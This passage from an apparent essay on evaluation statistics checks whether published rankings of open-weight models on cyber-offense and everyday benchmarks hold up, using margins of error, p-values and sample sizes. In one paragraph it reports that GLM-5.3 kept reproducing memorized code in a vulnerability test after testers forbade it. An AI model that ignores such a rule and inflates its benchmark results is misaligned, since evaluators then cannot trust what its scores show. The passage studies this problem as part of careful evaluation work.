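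3. Choose the gap that matters. It should follow from the decision, for instance the smallest lead that would justify paying more for a model. For marginal risk, it is the largest increase that the institute would tolerate. Showing with 80% probability that a new release is less than 5 points better than the earlier leader takes about 500 tasks with five attempts each, if the two are in fact equal.

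4. Size the test. Put the components and the gap into the formula, and raise the multiplier if the claim covers many pairs. If the result is unaffordable, the evaluator can compare two models instead of six, or limit the claim to the tested tasks. Running the 70 tasks anyway and hoping for a large gap is the worst choice, since a gap that clears the margin will probably be exaggerated.

5. Fix the analysis in advance. Before the main run, write down the stratum weights, the treatment of refusals, the pairs to compare, the correction for multiple comparisons and the rule for stopping. Huang would add the conditions under which the evaluator will call a comparison unresolved, so that nobody has to force a verdict out of weak data.

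## What published comparisons of open-weight models show

Recent tests of open-weight models on dual-use tasks often rank the models without giving a margin of error. Many report enough counts to calculate one, or at least to calculate how consistent the results would have to be for the ranking to hold. Government institutes tend to test the strongest open models, regardless of size. For models of similar size, the larger samples come from tests of small models, mostly on harmless tasks.

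### AISI's 70 tasks

In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on the same suite that the invented leaderboard takes its task counts from. The 18 easiest tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience. The rest are 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert tasks. The expert tasks usually require ten or more years of experience. Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were about four months older, and V4-Pro performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

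AISI also ran the models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was itself behind the best closed models in cyber skill.

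AISI's headline finding is that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. The two figures are GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test, not the bounds of a confidence interval. V4-Pro's lag on the range test is longer than either figure, because it lost to a seven-month-old runner-up and so must be more than seven months behind the leaders.

"Comparable" is also ambiguous without a margin. It can mean that the test showed no clear difference, or that it showed the difference is small. If AISI's results vary as much as those on the invented leaderboard, the 95% margin for a gap between two models is 3.6 points when the same tasks are rerun and 10.5 points when the tasks are new. Two models with equal scores could then be 10 points apart on tasks of this kind. AISI adds that GLM-5.2 matches the two closed models at all four difficulty levels, but under the same assumption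 the margins for single levels range from about 18 points (25 apprentice tasks) to 31 points (8 expert tasks). The expert margin would be smaller if all the models scored near zero at that level.

Each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. This suggests that the matches don't depend on a tight token limit, but it isn't an independent replication because the full suite includes the original 70 tasks.

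The lag can also change only in jumps, because it is the age of whichever closed model has a similar score. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reads AISI's chart as placing V4-Pro somewhere between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Opus 4.5, released that November. V4-Pro is eight months behind if it is matched with GPT-5 and five if it is matched with Opus 4.5, and a few points on one score could change which model it is matched with.

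### What a lag in months measures

Other evaluators have estimated different lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government, put V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That figure covers science, mathematics and software engineering as well as cyber tasks, so it doesn't contradict AISI's estimate of five months. A study by the research firm Lyptus used 291 cyber tasks and put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

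A lag in months also depends on how fast the closed models are improving. Evaluators often measure this by a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a stated reliability. If the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, the closed models' time horizon is

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as long as the open models'.

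AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and reports that the gap has since narrowed. Whether the gap in capability has also narrowed depends on the doubling time, *D*. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber time horizons doubled every 8 months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. If the frontier really sped up between the two estimates, closed models had a time horizon 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open ones in 2025, and 1.8 to 2.8 times as long in 2026. The lag in months would then have shrunk without the capability gap narrowing.

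But the February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so it may correct the earlier estimate rather than show acceleration. If 4.7 months applies to both years, the gap did narrow, with the ratio falling from between 2.4 and 4.4 to between 1.8 and 2.8. This reading seems a little more natural, though either way the 2026 figure comes from only two open models. For AISI's purpose, the gap in months matters more than the ratio, because AISI wants to know how long defenders have to prepare before a capability becomes available without safeguards.

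Token budgets can affect measured capability as much as the lag of open models does. In the Lyptus study, raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, nearly twice the estimated lag of open models.

This matters because open models are cheap to run. A range run of 100 million tokens cost AISI's testers roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro (at the developers' advertised prices). An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If V4-Pro's results vary from run to run, its lag may be shorter at equal cost than at equal tokens.

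### Kimi K3 against GLM-5.2

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, and well below the best closed models. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. GLM-5.2 has about a quarter as many in total, with 40 billion active. Any lead for Kimi K3 is therefore evidence about the highest capability available to an attacker with a lot of hardware, but weak evidence about which developer gets more capability from a model of a given size.

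The test included ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets from triggering a crash towards *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

The institutes' chart has 95% intervals for each model, but the comparison needs a paired margin. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the two models' gaps on single tasks. The 8-point lead exceeds its 95% margin only if

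1.96 × *s* / √41 < 8 points,

which requires *s* to be below about 26 points. On the invented leaderboard it is 45, but attempts there either succeed or fail. The gaps between the two leading models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which also gives partial credit, had a standard deviation of about 28 points. With that value the margin would be 8.6, and the lead would narrowly miss it. Two models that both stall early on most tasks could have much smaller gaps than that, so the lead may well be real. The institutes could settle the matter by publishing the paired result.

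The 41 tasks also all come from one program, V8. Clustering tasks by program seems right for a claim about software in general, but with only one cluster the evaluator can't compute a margin of error. The result is evidence about exploiting V8 and may not apply to a server or a router.

Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0% to 8.6%, so a true rate of one in fifteen on tasks like these is still possible. The most capable closed models averaged 20 out of 41. If a closed model solved 20 tasks and Kimi K3 solved none, a split that uneven would occur between equally good models about twice in a million comparisons. The difference would remain statistically significant after any correction for multiple comparisons.

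In the other part, "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs. Its other nine runs average about 15.3 steps, so the completed run accounts for less than half of its lead over GLM-5.2.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge than earlier ones. A six-step lead could therefore come from overcoming a single obstacle. This fits AISI's earlier test, in which GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

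The counts of completed attacks are weaker evidence than the average number of steps completed, because they reduce each long run to a yes or no. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten runs, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Fisher's test gives p-values of about 0.06 and 0.02 when Kimi K3 is compared with each of them. In AISI's May results, as Help Net Security reported them, GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten runs, and the p-value for the difference from Kimi K3 is 0.58. Telling a 10% completion rate from a 30% one with 80% probability would take about 60 runs per model.

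Ten runs on one network can show that a model is better at attacking that network, but they show very little about how well it would attack a different one. More runs would not fix this larger problem. "The Last Ones" also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Still, the results from the exploit tasks, the range and Irregular's separate scenarios all favor Kimi K3 over GLM-5.2. It is reasonable to believe that Kimi K3 is ahead, although none of the three tests would establish that on its own for new tasks.

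### Pooled scores and benchmarks that disagree

The joint assessment also gives each model one overall cyber score. CAISI calculates it with a method inspired by item response theory, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Most models' scores combine several benchmarks from different areas of cyber work, but Kimi K3's score uses only ExploitBench, so its uncertainty interval is wider.

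The interval should be wider when there are fewer tasks, but it probably still isn't wide enough, because a single ability score assumes that a model's strength at exploits carries over to other areas of cyber work. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at exploits compared with those areas, its score will be off by an amount that can't be estimated from 41 exploit tasks.

CAISI's own results from 2025 show how much this can matter. In December of that year, CAISI published an evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with these scores for the open-weight models on two cyber benchmarks:

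| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |

Kimi K2 Thinking leads gpt-oss by 8.3 points on CVE-Bench but trails it by 9.5 on Cybench. An evaluator who had used only one of them would have reported a clear winner, but a different one for each benchmark. CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking improved on the previous open-weight frontier, but on cyber tasks that is true of CVE-Bench and not of Cybench.

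The reversal may be a real difference in strengths or just noise, and CAISI's table doesn't include the margins of error needed to tell which. If CAISI used all 40 Cybench tasks, a gap of 9.5 points would exceed its margin only if the gaps on single tasks had a standard deviation below about 31 points. DeepSeek R1's last place is much better supported. It trails gpt-oss by 33 points on Cybench, more than twice the 14-point margin that the invented leaderboard's variation would imply, and it is also last on CVE-Bench.

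For V4-Pro, CAISI did publish margins on its pooled score, which here covers all subjects:

| Model | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

Assuming that these are 95% margins with independent errors, V4-Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini has a margin of √(28² + 46²), or 54 points. The test therefore narrowly fails to separate V4-Pro from a small closed model, and both scored 32% on the only cyber benchmark in the set. V4-Pro's 199-point deficit to Opus 4.6 is well outside its margin of 39. On the 400-point scale, that gap gives Opus 4.6 about three times the odds of solving a given task. Readers can use the margins to check any pair in the table quickly, which makes this the most useful of the government publications for comparing models.

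### A handful of scenarios

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses a suite called CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out an attack over several dependent stages. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on it. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but solved no scenario, and that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one. On FrontierCyber, a harder suite of real targets, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

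Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that by October 2026 GLM-5.3 had solved three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so they are one of the few size-matched pairs at the top of the field. If both faced the same 13 scenarios, GLM-5.3 leads by three to none. When only one of two equally good models solves each of three scenarios, the same model solves all three a quarter of the time. If Kimi K3 solved just one scenario, the p-value for its difference from GLM-5.3 would be at least 0.5, whichever scenarios were involved.

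First solves like these still matter for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. But a count of scenarios solved "at least once" is of little use for ranking models without the number of attempts.

In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code, and Irregular also checked how the model reached its answers. Code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the reviewers examined. In some of those runs, that code gave the model an early clue, while in others it only confirmed a finding the model had already made. The instructions didn't forbid using memorized code, and cutting off internet access would not have prevented it. When Irregular forbade it in another test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code anyway.

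Memorization can distort a ranking because two equally skilled models may have memorized different programs. Each then does better on tasks built from the code it memorized, which adds to the model-by-task interaction. If one developer trained on more open-source code, its model gets an advantage across the whole test that would disappear on a company's private software.

The security firm A Security avoided this by generating new web applications with planted flaws. It gave seven models the same 100 leads to investigate, in labs with 14 flaws each, and ran every model three times. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% of the flaws in every run, ahead of GLM-5.3 with 86%. Those percentages correspond to 13 and 12 of the 14 flaws, a difference of one.

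The order also reverses under another reasonable score, the number of flaws a model found at least once over the three runs. GLM-5.3 was the only model that found them all, so V4.1 Flash presumably missed the same flaw each time. On this evidence, a user who can afford several runs might prefer GLM-5.3, though it cost $10.49 per confirmed finding, compared with $0.81 for V4.1 Flash. The test was also too easy to separate strong models, since a model that finds 12 of 14 flaws can improve by only two.

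Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a November 2026 test by the evaluation company Vals. The test compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a closed OpenAI model with restricted access, on two simulated company networks. The closed model met 81% of the objectives overall and DeepSeek met 73%. On the harder network, the closed model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.13 for that difference, even if the objectives are treated as independent. In fact they depend on each other, because an intruder who fails to get into the first network never reaches the second. With only two networks, the number of independent tasks is closer to two than to dozens.

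Refusals can prevent a comparison. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on it, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. UK AISI and CAISI dealt with this by testing the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an outside evaluator usually can't arrange.

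### Models of similar size on cyber tasks

A security team with one graphics card needs to know which small model is best, but relatively few studies have examined this. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey of research on AI-driven hacking in which only about 25% of the papers tested local or small models.

McGrath tested open-weight models on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop for practising attacks. They included a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, a Qwen with 27 billion and a Devstral with 24 billion, according to a summary by Mark0 under the same title. The models passed up to 98.5% of attempts at single-step attacks but did badly at attacks with several steps. The test shows clearly what models of this size can and can't do, but most of its tasks will barely help to rank them, because scores are at the ceiling for single-step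 attacks and close to the floor for the rest.

Older models have been tested on larger samples. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) ran six open-weight models on eight cyber tests, five times each. The tests included breaking into two simulated networks, recognizing phishing messages and websites, spotting vulnerable code, and answering multiple-choice questions about threats. Five of the tests had 500 items each. The models date from 2024, so the scores don't measure current capability, but they show how much models of the same size can differ.

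| Test | Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat questions | 71.0 | 58.4 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| Malicious messages | 87.0 | 83.4 | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| Malicious websites | 66.8 | 67.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Chain network | 8.3 | 9.7 | 77.8 | 100.0 |
| Average of all eight tests | 51.4 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 71.8 |

Models of about the same size can perform clearly differently or be impossible to tell apart. On the threat questions, the 4-billion-parameter Phi leads the 3-billion-parameter Llama by 12.6 points. The margin of error for a difference between two models on 500 questions is about 6 points, even without pairing their answers by question, so the lead is statistically significant. It would remain significant after correcting for comparisons among all fifteen pairs of open models. The two 70-billion-parameter Llamas differ by 0.2 points on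 the same questions, which is one question in 500.

The overall averages are much less reliable. Phi leads the small Llama by 1.2 points, but only because of the threat questions. On the other seven tests, the Llama averages 49.0 and Phi 48.6. Among the large models, Llama 3.3 leads by 3.1 points, and 2.8 of those points come from the chain network, where it took over every machine in all five runs. Zhang and colleagues weight all eight tests equally, so five runs on one simulated network count for as much as 500 phishing messages.

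None of these tests covers biological or chemical misuse. The closest result for virology is still from Neuhof and Benjamini's reanalysis of MMLU, which could barely distinguish between the models.

### What harmless tasks add

Researchers who compare many small models on everyday tasks can afford hundreds of items per test, and their results are a rough guide to how close such models usually are. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. The task was to sort a user's request, such as "Set an alarm for 7am", into the right category. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to voice assistants, each model classified the same 500 requests once. The top five were all models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

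| Model | Accuracy on MASSIVE |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 68.6% |

Ganesh and colleagues compared all ten pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the requests that one model got right and the other got wrong. They found no significant differences and reported p-values between 0.14 and 0.34. That range can hardly be right for every pair. The second- and third-place models differ by a single request, so their p-value should be close to 1 unless they agreed on almost every other request. The conclusion still holds, because larger p-values would only strengthen it.

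Two of the p-values also let us estimate how often similar models disagree. Qwen2-7B-Instruct leads Qwen2.5-7B by 12 requests (p = 0.34) and Llama-3.1-8B by 15 (p = 0.14). McNemar's test gives those values only if the models in each pair disagreed on roughly 90 to 160 of the 500 requests. With that much disagreement, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 to 7 percentage points. The top five models span 3.2 points, so even 500 requests are too few to rank them.

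Models of similar size can still score very differently. Pythia-6.9B, an older model that was not trained to follow instructions, scored 10.0% on the same requests, 62 points below another model of about 7 billion parameters. The models with close scores at the top are all fairly recent and capable. An evaluator who matches models only on parameter count may get a wide spread that mostly reflects when the models came out and how their developers trained them.

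The top model also depends on the test. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 came first over all eight datasets in the main ranking, but on MASSIVE it tied for eleventh place, almost 10 points behind Qwen2-7B-Instruct. That gap is too large to attribute to chance in a single planned comparison. The models seem to differ in which kinds of task they do well, similar to the reversal between Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss.

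Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited 15 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 500 items from each of five benchmarks, in five wordings. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the five main models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% over four of the wordings. Qwen-2.5-7B beat Mistral-7B, which is nearly the same size, by 11.4 points. The unpaired margin of error for that difference is at most 4.5 points, so 500 items are enough to rank the two models on these questions.

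But wording alone made a 37-point difference between Gemma-3-4B's best and worst results, almost twice the gap between the first and last of the five models. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to wording. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, rewording changed the score of Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, by 8 points and that of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral by 50.

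The fifth wording asked the models to reason before they answered, and their ranking on it depended on the scoring rule. The original program read only the first character of each response, so it marked any response that began with "The" or "Let" as wrong, and accuracy fell below 20% for all five models. Karmakar and Chatterjee then scored the same responses in two other ways, by searching the text for a phrase such as "Final answer" and by having the model add a single letter at the end.

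| Model | First character | Text search | Added letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |

Qwen-2.5-7B ranks fourth, last or first, depending on the rule. With 500 shared items, most of the gaps behind those rankings are too large to be due to chance. Confidence intervals would have been narrow in all three columns, even though the number in the first column is meaningless. An evaluator who tests models on multiple-choice virology questions could make the same mistake.

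Results on these harmless tasks suggest that the 12-point spread between models A and F is realistic for capable models of similar size, though they don't show which model is more dangerous. They also suggest that the top few models on such a list will often score within two or three points of one another. Distinguishing models that close would take thousands of items. Zhang and colleagues used 500 in each of their largest cyber tests, Lyptus used 291 tasks, and AISI has 96 in its full suite.

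### The studies side by side

The table covers tests that have counts of tasks or runs for at least two open-weight models. The gap is the largest difference between open-weight models in the results discussed above.

| Study | Tasks | Attempts per model | Largest gap | Is the order supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 70 | 5 per task | Reported only as matches with closed models | GLM-5.2 above V4-Pro is plausible, but has no stated margin |
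| UK AISI and CAISI, exploits | 41, all in V8 | 41 samples | 8 points, Kimi K3 over GLM-5.2 | Only if single-task gaps have a standard deviation below 26 points |
| UK AISI and CAISI, cyber range | 1 network | 10 runs | 6 of 32 steps, Kimi K3 over GLM-5.2 | Probably for this network, unknown for others |
| CAISI, Cybench | 40 in the full benchmark | Not stated | 33 points, gpt-oss over DeepSeek R1 | Last place yes, first place no |
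| Irregular's scenarios, in Help Net Security | 13 | Not stated | 3 scenarios, GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2 | No |
| A Security's labs, in Infosecurity Magazine | 14 flaws per lab | 3 runs | 1 flaw in 14, V4.1 Flash over GLM-5.3 | No, and another score reverses it |
| Zhang and colleagues, threat questions, 3B and 4B models | 500 | 5 runs | 12.6 points, Phi over Llama | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, threat questions, 70B models | 500 | 5 runs | 0.2 points | No |
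| Ganesh and colleagues, top five on MASSIVE | 500 | 1 per task | 3.2 points | No |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee, two 7B models on ARC-Challenge | 500 | 1 in each of 4 wordings | 11.4 points, Qwen over Mistral | Yes, for these questions and this scoring rule |
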